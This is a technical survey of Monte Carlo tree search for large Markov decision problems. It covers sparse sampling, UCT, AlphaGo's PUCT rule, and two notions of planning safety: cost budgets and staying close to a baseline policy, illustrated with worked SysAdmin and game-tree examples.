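# Monte Carlo tree search for planning in large decision problems, and its limits when behaviour must stay close to a safe baseline

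## Planning from the current state, and two kinds of safety constraint

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of algorithms that simulate many possible futures from the current situation and choose the action that turned out best on average. The method became famous through AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016. It appeals more widely because the time needed for one decision depends on how many futures the program simulates and how long they run, rather than on the number of situations that could arise, which is far too large to list in many practical problems.

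Plain tree search maximises reward in whatever simulator it is given. Someone who already runs a network or a clinic by rules that work tolerably well will usually want some assurance before handing decisions over to it. Researchers have worked on two quite different kinds of assurance, both called safety. One limits a specified harm, and the other guarantees performance no worse than that of the existing rules.

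### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions made step by step under uncertainty. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward R(s, a). The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

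Rewards arrive over many steps, so comparing policies requires a single score. The usual one multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and adds up the results. The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on:

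Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state, and in each state it takes an action whose optimal Q is largest. Estimating those Q values for the current state is therefore enough for a program to choose an action.

The discount factor also determines the horizon, the number of future steps that matter to the decision. With γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one, and all rewards beyond step 90 together contribute at most 1% of the largest possible total. A common approximation for the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 20 here. Some problems end after a set number of steps, and that number is then the horizon.

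Planning also requires some access to the transition probabilities. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) assumed only a simulator, which they called a generative model. This program takes any state and action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. It provides less information than a full table of probabilities but more than a single run through the real world, because the planner can repeatedly restart it from any state.

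### The SysAdmin problem

A small maintenance problem called SysAdmin illustrates the sizes involved. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2003) used it as a running example, and it has been a standard benchmark since. An administrator looks after N computers, each either working or failed. At each step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, so there are N + 1 actions. A state lists the condition of every machine, so there are 2^N states.

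The version most relevant to safe tree search comes from *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023). The machines form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours. At each step, a working machine fails with probability 0.05, plus 0.3 for each failed neighbour, so the probability is 0.65 when both neighbours have failed. A rebooted machine is certain to work at the next step. The administrator receives a reward of 1 for each working machine and −1 for each failed one, and a reboot subtracts 1.

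Even this toy problem requires looking ahead. A planner that considered only the current step would never reboot a machine, because a reboot reduces the reward by 1 immediately and its benefits come later. A machine that would otherwise have stayed down then adds 1 per step instead of subtracting 1, and its neighbours no longer have the extra 0.3 risk of failure.

SysAdmin results need some care when carried from one paper to another, because the details of the problem vary. In Guestrin and colleagues' four-machine example, influence travels one way round the ring, and a working machine with a failed predecessor stays up with probability 0.475. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) has a 20-machine ring in which the same probability is 0.525 and the reward is the fraction of machines running. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses a two-way ring, where a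 repair is likely but not certain to succeed. The growth in size is common to all of them. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) counts (N + 1) · 2^N state-action pairs, the same as in Castellini's version.

### A policy for every state, or an action for one

The classical algorithms compute a policy for all states at once. Value iteration starts from a guess at V for every state, often zero. It then sweeps through the states, replacing each V(s) with the right-hand side of the equation above, maximised over actions. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Policy iteration first computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. It then switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

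With four machines there are 16 states and 80 state-action pairs, and either method finishes immediately. With 35 machines there are about 34.4 billion states and 1.24 trillion state-action pairs. A table with one eight-byte number per state would take 275 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. A table of Q values would take nearly 10 terabytes.

The transition probabilities are a much worse problem. From the state in which all 35 machines work, any subset of them may fail by the next step, so all 34 billion states are possible successors, and a direct update of that one state sums over all of them. A full sweep of such updates takes on the order of the number of states squared times the number of actions, or about 4 × 10^22 operations. At a trillion operations a second, one sweep would take more than 1,300 years. Solving the linear equations of policy iteration by matrix inversion would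 take even longer, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of states.

In practice, problems arise with far fewer than 35 machines. Guestrin and colleagues considered it infeasible even to represent an explicit value function for more than about ten. A laptop can now store a value for each state of a 25-machine ring, but their limit has held up fairly well as a rule of thumb for the whole computation. Castellini and colleagues ran two algorithms of the policy-iteration type, which compute a whole policy, on a laptop with 10 gigabytes of memory. One handled up to 10 machines and the other up to 12. A complete transition table for 13 machines would have taken about 7.5 gigabytes.

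One approach is to exploit the problem's structure. Each machine's next state depends directly only on its own state and those of its neighbours, so the transitions can be described compactly even when the full table is too large to write down. Guestrin and colleagues approximated the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions, each involving only a few machines, and reported results on problems with more than 10^40 states. The approach needs an MDP with the right structure and a good choice of simple functions. Guestrin and colleagues also pointed out that compact transitions do not guarantee a compact value function, so the result is an approximation whose quality depends on the problem.

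Online planning also avoids the table, by computing an action only for the agent's current state, when it must act, and starting again in the next state. Kearns and colleagues argued for this approach because, with N states, merely reading the transition table can take time proportional to N², and writing down a policy takes space proportional to N. A planner that takes in one state and returns one action does neither. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, calls the approach decision-time planning and describes its usual form, a search tree with the current state at its root and a fixed budget of computation for each decision.

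A simulator suits this arrangement well. To simulate one step of the 35-machine ring, a program needs at most 35 random draws, one for each machine, and does not have to process the other 34 billion states. Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of sampling can find a near-optimal action in a time that does not depend on the number of states. Strictly, the program must still represent the states it visits, which at worst adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the total number of states, but a SysAdmin state takes only 35 bits. The running time does grow exponentially with the horizon. UCT, the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search, devotes more of its simulations to the actions that look promising.

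Online planning makes it harder to check a policy's safety in advance. A finished policy table gives an action without a search, and an engineer can inspect the table or compute the policy's exact value before anyone relies on it. An online planner's policy exists only as a program, so finding out what it would do in a state requires running the search there. Certifying it state by state would require enumerating the states, which the method was meant to avoid. Any guarantee for a large problem therefore has to come from a proof about the algorithm.

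### A cost budget

The first assurance adds a second signal to the MDP. Besides the reward, each step now carries a cost c(s, a), and the designer sets an upper limit Δ on its expected total. The planner's task becomes

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ Δ

An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the leading framework for safe sequential decisions under uncertainty. One reason for its popularity, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the value function, so existing methods carry over easily. *SGPC* (November 2026) still formulates safe reinforcement learning this way.

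Suppose one machine in the ring holds a hospital's patient records. The designer counts the steps that machine is down and allows an expected total of 2 over 100 steps. The administrator may now neglect other machines to protect this one, even though the reward alone would not require it.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy that leaves the records machine down for all 100 steps in 2% of runs, and never in the others, meets the budget exactly. The planner must also account for risks that did not materialise. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a 50/50 gamble that costs C when lost. The gamble adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost even when it is won, so the planner must not treat its budget as untouched after a win.

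A cost budget protects only against harms that someone has specified as costs. The algorithm of Kurečka and colleagues also needs a simulator that returns costs along with rewards, and its estimate of the expected cost can be no more accurate than that simulator. If each failed neighbour adds 0.1 to a machine's risk of failure in the simulator but 0.3 in reality, a working machine between two failed neighbours fails 25% of the time in simulation and 65% of the time in reality. Running more simulations would not correct this error, because the average would converge to the simulator's expected cost, not the true one.

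In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier cost-constrained search because the models fast enough for planning at decision time are often inaccurate. They train a separate cost estimator in advance on a slower but more accurate simulator. This reduces the problem, but the guarantee now depends on the second simulator, which they accept may also differ from the real world.

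### Closeness to a baseline

The second kind of safety constraint allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term" and distinguish two sources of uncertainty that a cost budget tends to conflate. Internal uncertainty is the randomness of a process whose probabilities are known, as when a machine may fail even though the model has its failure probability right. Parametric uncertainty is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Laroche and colleagues aim to address parametric uncertainty, whereas constrained MDPs address internal uncertainty.

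In this setting, an organisation has a trusted baseline policy, against which it will judge any new one, and a log of what happened while the baseline was running. It cannot experiment further before committing to a change. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to assess, and software that runs on many devices and is slow to patch. For large SysAdmin rings, Castellini and colleagues wrote a baseline by hand: do nothing if all machines are on, reboot a random one if all are off, and otherwise reboot the nearest machine that is off.

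The estimated model is an MDP whose transition probabilities are the frequencies observed in the log. These frequencies can be badly wrong where there is little data. For example, the log for a ring of seven machines might contain a single record of doing nothing while all seven work. If all seven were still working at the next step, the estimated model gives that outcome a probability of 1, but the true probability is 0.95^7, or about 0.70. A planner compares many such estimates and picks the highest, so it tends to choose state-action pairs whose values are overestimated by chance. A better optimiser makes this worse because it finds more of these pairs.

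Safe policy improvement aims to compute from the log a policy that, with high probability, is not worse than the baseline by more than a set margin. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, does this by keeping the baseline's action probabilities wherever the log has too few observations and optimising the rest.

This protection is also incomplete, because it is only relative to the baseline. If the baseline lets the hospital's records machine fail every week, a policy that does the same still satisfies the constraint. A cost budget would catch that failure, provided that the simulator modelled it correctly. Neither constraint can replace the other. A budget suits a known hazard in a well-understood system, whereas closeness to the baseline is better when the existing routine is decent and the model is doubtful.

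It is an open question whether tree search still scales independently of the number of states under either constraint. There is reason for hope with a cost budget, because the simulator only has to return one more number at each step. Staying close to a baseline requires data as well as time, and the amounts needed may grow at different rates. Castellini and colleagues generated logs of 5,000 runs of 15 steps for their seven-machine ring, so each log had 75,000 observations for 1,024 state-action pairs. With 35 machines, a log of that size could cover at most one pair in 16 million.

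## Sparse sampling and UCT, 1996 to 2006

A planner with a simulator can improve on an existing policy without building a search tree. For each action available in the current state, it simulates many runs that begin with that action and follow the existing policy afterwards, then takes the action with the highest average total reward. Backgammon players call such a set of simulated games a rollout.

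*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), which dates from 1996 but was posted to arXiv only in 2025, described Monte Carlo search as a general way to improve a controller while it runs. The method starts from a baseline policy and is meant to improve on it, which is also the aim of safe policy improvement.

### One step of improvement on a baseline

If P is the existing policy, the rollout average for action a in state s estimates Q(s, a) under P. The improved policy P′ takes the action with the highest estimate. This is one round of policy iteration, computed only for the agent's current state.

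With exact values, P′ is at least as good as P in every state of an MDP. Taking the best first action and then following P cannot be worse than following P throughout. The same holds in every later state, so switching to the better action at each step never lowers the expected total reward. The theory does not predict the size of the gain, and Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by how large it was.

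Backgammon was a convenient test because a program can model its dice and rules exactly. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, whose expected results often differ by only about 0.01 points. A game ends in a win or loss of one, two or three points, so in an even position the average of 10,000 simulated games still has a standard error of at least 0.01. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that a decision needed 10,000 or more games per move, or hundreds of thousands in total. They reduced the total to tens of thousands by dropping any move that, judging by the games so far, was very unlikely to be the best or was practically as good as the leading move. Each simulated game involved another 25 to 30 decisions, so choosing one move by rollout took about a million decisions by the base policy, spread over 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

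Rollouts helped weak players most in absolute terms. One simple neural network, about as good as a human beginner, lost 0.65 points a game to Tesauro's program TD-Gammon when it chose moves directly. With rollouts, it lost 0.02. A better network went from losing 0.32 points a game to winning 0.04. On a set of 800 test positions, rollouts cut the average loss per move by a factor of 2.5 for a random policy and by 3.2 to 3.9 for the simple networks.

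Full rollouts were too slow with larger networks, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each simulated game after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. This reduced the loss of a network with ten hidden units from 0.0152 to 0.0032 points per move, below the 0.005 to 0.006 they estimated for the best human players. A network with 80 hidden units did even better, but that result deserves less weight because the same network had produced the data used for grading.

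The theoretical guarantee does not fully cover these games, because the base policy plays both sides in a rollout. The argument for MDPs therefore shows an improvement only against an opponent who follows the base policy. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994), an earlier presentation of the method, Galperin called a proof of improvement "formidable". He was concerned that the learned evaluation might systematically fail to account for some important strategy, which would then be missing from the simulated games too.

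With N simulated games per move, B moves and D steps to the end, rollouts take time proportional to N · B · D, whereas searching every continuation takes time of order B^D. Rollouts save this time by leaving all later decisions to P. If a first move is good only when followed by a second move that P would never make, its rollout average will be poor. To find the optimal action, a planner must also optimise the later decisions.

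### Sparse sampling

The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, first published in 1999 and in full in 2002, does this with a recursive estimate. Let V̂_h(s) be the estimated value of state s with h steps to go. The recursion starts from V̂_0(s) = 0 and continues with

Q̂_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (1/C) · Σ V̂_{h−1}(s′)

V̂_h(s) = the largest Q̂_h(s, a) over all actions a

The sum runs over C next states drawn from the simulator. To act in state s, the planner computes Q̂_H(s, a) for every action and chooses the action with the largest estimate. With k actions, the calculation forms a tree H levels deep in which each state has kC children. For two actions and C = 3, the tree has 6 states at the first level, 36 at the second and 6^H at the bottom.

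C need not grow with the number of possible next states. Suppose that all 35 machines of a SysAdmin ring are working and the administrator does nothing. Any of 34 billion states may follow. A thousand samples give a good estimate of the average value of the next state, which is all that the formula for Q̂ uses, even though they give almost no idea of how likely each state is. The precision of an average depends on how widely the values vary and on the number of samples, not on the number of possible states. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

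More exactly, let Rmax be the largest possible reward in absolute value. No state value can then exceed Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ). Kearns and colleagues bound the probability that sampling C next states, with their true values known, puts Q wrong by more than λ:

probability of an error above λ ≤ e^(−λ²C/Vmax²)

The bound does not depend on the number of states, but the argument requires C fresh samples for every state-action pair in the tree. These samples can be drawn on demand from a simulator, but not from a log of past operation.

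The true values of the next states are not in fact known, and the planner uses estimates from one level further down. If those are wrong by at most α_n, the estimates one level up are wrong by at most

α_{n+1} = γ · (λ + α_n)

The recursion starts at α_0 = Vmax because the values at the bottom of the tree are set to zero. Each level adds a sampling error of λ, while discounting shrinks the total. After H levels, the error is at most λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H · Vmax. The first term bounds the accumulated sampling error, and the second becomes negligible if the tree is deep enough.

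An agent that plans this way will lose a little at each step, and these losses can add up by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). To keep the total loss below ε, Kearns and colleagues therefore choose

λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4

H = log_γ(λ/Vmax), rounded up

C = (Vmax²/λ²) · (2H · log(kH · Vmax²/λ²) + log(Rmax/λ))

With these settings, the expected total reward from every state is within ε of the optimum, and this bound accounts for the chance of a bad sample. Each decision takes O((kC)^H) time.

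### What the guarantee costs

This bound is very large even for a small problem with two actions, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and ε = 1. Values can be as large as 10, so an error of 1 is not a demanding target. The formulas give λ = 0.0025 and a depth H of 79. With natural logarithms, C is about 55 billion samples for each action at each state in the tree, and the bound (kC)^H is about 10^872.

A shorter horizon lowers the bound, but it remains impractically large. With γ = 0.5, H is only 5 and C is about 97,000, yet the bound is still about 3 × 10^26. Much of this is due to cautious constants, and a far smaller tree may well find a good action. But even ignoring the formulas and setting C = 10 and H = 10 would put 20^10, or about 10 trillion, states at the bottom of the tree, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

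Methods whose cost does depend on the number of states can be much cheaper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets sparse sampling beside methods that sample every state-action pair and then compute a complete policy. The best of these need a number of simulator calls proportional to

(number of states) · (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

This bound grows linearly with the number of states and only polynomially with the horizon. For an MDP with two actions and as many states as the 35-machine ring, it comes to about 7 × 10^13 calls, leaving out constants, and the result is a policy for every state. The sparse sampling bound does not depend on the number of states, but it is so large that, by the same calculation, it is the smaller of the two only beyond about 10^869 states, which would take a ring of nearly 2,900 machines.

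Kearns and colleagues knew this and suggested ways to reduce the computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree less important, so the planner can take fewer samples there. Sampling γ^(2i) · C times at depth i reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which in the worked case still has hundreds of digits. The planner can also merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state, so that no level needs more than N₀ nodes if only N₀ states are reachable from the current one. In a deterministic problem the tree has only k^H branches, although with two actions and H = 79 that is still 6 × 10^23. A rough estimate of the value function can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree, so that a shallower tree is enough. Tesauro and Galperin's shortened rollouts used the same idea.

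No algorithm that relies only on a simulator can entirely avoid exponential growth in the number of calls. Kearns and colleagues proved this with a problem in which two actions lead left or right down a binary tree of depth H. One randomly chosen leaf carries a reward, and all other rewards are zero. With no clue to which leaf it is, a planner needs on the order of 2^H calls to find it. Here H is log_γ(ε), so the number of calls grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^6.6 when γ = 0.9 and (1/ε)^69 when γ = 0.99.

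For a fixed discount factor, this lower limit is polynomial in 1/ε, but the number of samples that sparse sampling needs grows somewhat faster than polynomially. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. Each level of the tree needs about 1/ε² samples and there are about log(1/ε) levels, so the total is of order (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), where the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Kearns and colleagues left open whether a polynomial algorithm exists.

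Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, proved a polynomial bound on runtime for any state space and a finite number of actions, using only a simulator. They write the value after n rounds of value iteration as a rough first estimate plus a series of corrections, each the difference between two successive rounds. The early terms are large but quick to compute, so the algorithm samples them heavily. Later corrections are slow to compute but small, so they need only a few samples. Sparse sampling, in contrast, takes the same large number of samples at every level.

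Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo*, say that Beck and colleagues reduced the computation required from quasi-polynomial to polynomial, although it still depends on the number of actions. The improvement does little for long horizons. Beck and colleagues warn that the exponent can become arbitrarily large as the discount factor approaches 1, which may make the method impractical. In the worked case, their basic sample size would have to be at least 1,600, and each further round would multiply the computation by more than that.

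Guaranteeing faster planning requires changing the problem or knowing more about it. SmoothCruiser, an algorithm by Grill and colleagues, needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, but its objective also rewards the agent for randomising its actions. This extra term smooths the maximum in the recursion, so the planner can use rougher estimates of each action's value. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, found that SmoothCruiser needs a very large number of recursive calls even for small MDPs.

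*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) replaces the tree with layers of sampled states that all actions share. The planner draws one set of next states for a whole layer and reweights it for each action according to how likely that action was to lead to each state. The bounds are polynomial in the horizon, provided the distributions overlap enough for reweighting to work and some further regularity conditions hold. The basic version needs the transition probabilities, but a smoothed version can work from a simulator. The binary tree with one hidden reward has no overlap, since left and right lead to entirely different states.

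### UCT

Sparse sampling samples a plainly bad action as often as the best one. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári set out to sample selectively. They noted that ignoring half of the actions at each of D levels would cut a planner's work by a factor of 2^D, or over a thousand for ten levels. They also wanted the planner to have a small probability of error if stopped early and to converge to the best action given enough time.

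Their algorithm, UCT, builds the tree from repeated simulations that all start at the current state. Later accounts divide each simulation into four steps. Maloof, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a set of lecture slides, gives them as follows:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows a selection rule down the tree until it reaches a state with an untried action.
2. Expansion: it takes an untried action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
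3. Simulation: from the new state, it chooses actions at random until the run ends.
4. Backpropagation: it goes back up the path, increasing the visit counts and adding the reward to each node's record.

Winands's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* calls the third step the play-out because the step shares its name with the whole cycle. Kocsis and Szepesvári's original version differs slightly in that it is a single recursive function that records the actions along an episode. It can cut the episode off at some depth and use an evaluation function there. When time runs out, the algorithm returns the root action with the highest average reward.

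The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Playing only the machine that looks best risks missing a better one that had an unlucky start, while testing the others costs money. The total expected loss from not always playing the best machine is called regret. For a large class of payoff distributions, no strategy can keep its growth below the order of the logarithm of the number of plays. A simple rule called UCB1 achieves that order. After t plays in all, it chooses the machine i with the largest value of

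average payoff of i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

where n_i is the number of times the gambler has played machine i. The bonus shrinks as a machine is played more and grows slowly while it is neglected, so UCB1 never abandons any machine completely. The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality. For independent payoffs between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution, the probability that an average is too low by more than the bonus is at most t⁻⁴, and the same holds for its being too high.

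UCT treats every state in the tree, at each depth, as a separate bandit problem. The actions are the machines, and a payoff is the total discounted reward from that point to the end of the simulation. The general bonus is 2·C_p·√(ln t / n), where the constant C_p has to suit the problem. Setting C_p to 1/√2 gives the UCB1 bonus. PUCT, AlphaGo's later version of the rule, scales the bonus by a learned policy.

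### A small tree in numbers

Suppose the root offers actions A and B. Action A ends the run with a payoff of 0.5. Action B leads to a state where the agent must choose between B1, which pays 0.2, and B2, which pays 0.9. The best action at the root is therefore B, with a value of 0.9. There is no discounting, the search uses the UCB1 bonus, and the tree is small enough to store completely, so no random play-out is needed.

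The program begins by trying each root action once. Simulation 1 takes A and receives 0.5. Simulation 2 takes B, happens to continue with B1, and receives 0.2. The next four simulations run as follows, with each score made up of an average and a bonus:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path taken | Payoff | Average of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 + 1.177 = 1.677 | 0.200 + 1.177 = 1.377 | A | 0.5 | 0.200 |
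| 4 | 0.500 + 1.048 = 1.548 | 0.200 + 1.482 = 1.682 | B, then B2 | 0.9 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.500 + 1.177 = 1.677 | 0.550 + 1.177 = 1.727 | B, then B2 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.500 + 1.269 = 1.769 | 0.667 + 1.036 = 1.703 | A | 0.5 | 0.667 |

After simulation 3, the program would recommend A. In simulation 4 it returns to B only because B has the larger bonus, and there it takes B2, which it has not yet tried. In simulation 5 it applies the same rule twice, first at the root and then below B, where B2 scores 2.077 and B1 scores 1.377. By simulation 6, B has the higher average, but the program tries A again because A has had fewer visits. If the program stopped now, it would correctly recommend B.

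The last column shows why bandit theory does not carry over directly. A slot machine's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but the average of B rises from 0.200 to 0.667 only because the program's choices below B change. In a larger tree, the payoffs of an action drift in this way at every level as the search beneath it improves. A run of early failures may therefore mean only that the program has not yet found the good continuation.

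The average of B keeps rising towards 0.9 but always stays a little below it, because the program occasionally goes back to B1. After 100 visits to the state below B, it has chosen B1 about 9 times, and the average is about 0.84. After 10,000 visits, it has chosen B1 about 33 times, and the average is about 0.898. The number of bad choices grows roughly as log n, where n is the number of visits, so their effect on the average shrinks as log n / n.

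### The theorem of 2006

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem extends this pattern to trees of any depth. It assumes an MDP with a finite horizon D, rewards between 0 and 1, and a UCB1 bonus multiplied by D to allow for larger total rewards. The theorem states that after n simulations, the estimated value at the root has a bias of order log n / n, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as some power of 1/n.

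The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. With one step to go, the payoffs do not drift, and the known results for UCB1 apply. Kocsis and Szepesvári then analyse UCB1 for payoffs that do drift, as long as their averages converge and stay close to their expected values. They argue that if the payoffs at one level meet these conditions, those at the level above will too. The paper only sketches the argument and omits most of the proofs for lack of space. The argument later turned out to have a gap, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) analyses a version of UCT with a polynomial bonus instead of the logarithmic one.

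Even taken at face value, the theorem says little about how many simulations are enough. The bound on the probability of error is a constant times (1/n) raised to the power

(ρ/2) · (Δ/36)²

where Δ is the gap in value between the best root action and its closest rival, and ρ is a positive constant that the paper does not specify. In the small tree Δ is 0.4. If ρ were 1, the power would be about 0.00006, and halving the bound would require multiplying the number of simulations by about 10^4877. The program in the example preferred the right action after six. The theorem shows that UCT eventually succeeds, but the evidence that it succeeds quickly has to come from experiments.

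Kocsis and Szepesvári also did not claim to have removed the exponential dependence on the horizon. For discounted problems, they cut off the search at a suitable depth, as Kearns and colleagues did, and remarked that the number of simulations needed for a near-optimal action has a similar bound. The number of states does not appear in their theorem or in the earlier result.

The number of likely next states does matter to UCT in practice, because the program can learn which actions to favour in a state only by returning to it. Kocsis and Szepesvári acknowledged that if few states recur, UCT becomes no better than sampling actions uniformly. In the 35-machine ring, if all machines work and the administrator does nothing, the chance that all still work at the next step is 0.95^35, or about 17%. Of 1,000 simulations that begin this way, about 166 return to the same state and about 9 reach each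 state with a single failure. Any particular pair of failures occurs less than once on average. If every second machine is down, even the most likely next state has a probability below 0.1%, so a search of 1,000 simulations would learn little about any state beyond the root.

### Game trees and sailing

The first experiments used random game trees, which model games such as Go in which a count at the end decides the winner. Two players take turns, and every move has a hidden value, between 0 and 127 for one player and between −127 and 0 for the other. The sign of the total decides who wins. Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with three other methods: plain Monte Carlo planning, which samples moves uniformly; a variant of plain Monte Carlo planning that passes the best value up the tree instead of the average; and alpha-beta search, the classical algorithm for such games, which skips branches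 that cannot affect the result. They averaged the results over 200 trees, with 200 runs on each.

Plain Monte Carlo planning stopped improving while its rate of wrong moves was still substantial. The variant did worse, although it would have found the right move eventually. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta, and could be faster if a small rate of error was acceptable. The comparison somewhat favours UCT because it assumes that alpha-beta moves at random until its search is complete, but Kocsis and Szepesvári found the same results when alpha-beta could pick the best-looking move from an incomplete search.

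They then varied the number of moves per position, B, and the depth, D. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), as it did for alpha-beta. A tree with two moves per position and depth 20 has about a million final positions, and the square root of that is 1,024. For eight moves and depth 8, the figures are 16.8 million and 4,096. These square roots show only the rate of growth, so the actual counts may be larger by a constant factor. Halving the exponent greatly reduces the number of simulations, but the number still grows exponentially with depth.

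These results also do not test the algorithm exactly as it was analysed. Moves in the game trees are deterministic, so values converge faster than in a random environment, and Kocsis and Szepesvári used a modified bonus that depends on the depth of the position. Their second experiment was closer to planning in an MDP. A sailing boat must cross a grid at the lowest cost while the wind changes at random. At each point it can sail in seven directions, but not directly into the wind, and each move costs between 1 and 8.6 depending on the wind.

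Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with two earlier planners, ARTDP, which updates stored state values along simulated paths, and PG-ID, a sampling method that searches to gradually increasing depths. They counted the simulator calls each planner needed to bring its average error over 1,000 random states below 0.1. On grids from 2 × 2 to 40 × 40, UCT needed significantly fewer calls than either, and it could handle much larger grids. UCT performed significantly worse when they replaced its UCB1 rule with one that chooses actions at random but favours those with better averages.

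The theorem does not cover the sailing problem, which has no fixed horizon, so UCT's success there was encouraging. The test was still easy in two respects. The search could stop before the end of the voyage and use an evaluation function, made by randomly changing the true optimal values by up to 10%. The problem was also small enough to compute those values by value iteration over all the states, since even the largest grid has only 38,400. Larger grids mean longer voyages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more states from that of a longer horizon.

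## AlphaGo and search guided by a learned policy, 2016 to 2026

Go has about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. UCT would need on the order of 10^180 simulations for a tree the size of Go's if the growth rate that Kocsis and Szepesvári measured in random game trees held. The strongest Go programs of the early 2010s nevertheless used tree search, but they played only at the level of strong amateurs.

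AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the breadth and depth of its search (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). One network picked out the moves worth considering, and another evaluated positions without playing the game to its end.

### The networks

The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move correctly 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

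They then made a copy and trained it by self-play against its own earlier versions, making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree search program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network estimates who will win from a position. Silver and colleagues trained it on more than 30 million positions from the improved policy's games against itself, taking only one from each game because an earlier version trained on whole games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of many rollouts played by the improved policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

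AlphaGo also kept ordinary rollouts, which used a much simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. This policy predicted human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

### PUCT term by term

AlphaGo's search has the same four steps as UCT, but it selects moves and evaluates positions differently. In each position s inside the tree, it follows the move a with the highest value of

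Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

This is the PUCT rule. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation from the simulations that have taken move a. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network assigned to move a before any search. N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen any move in this position, and n(s, a) is the number of times it has chosen move a. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus, and AlphaGo used c = 5 in its match against the European champion.

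After 100 simulations from a position, PUCT gives a bonus of about 0.33 to a move with a prior of 0.4 and 60 visits, and 0.05 to an untried move with a prior of 0.001. UCT would try every move once before repeating any, which takes 250 simulations in a typical Go position. Under PUCT, if the untried move needed a bonus of 0.5 to match the leading move's score, the search would not try it until after about 10,000 simulations.

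This saving depends on the quality of the prior. A strong move to which the network assigns a low probability can go unexplored for a long time. Orseau and Munos (2024) proved in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* that, in a specially built tree, the number of simulations AlphaZero's version of the rule needs can grow doubly exponentially with depth.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of one fast rollout to the end of the game. In effect, this combines the full and shortened rollouts of Tesauro and Galperin.

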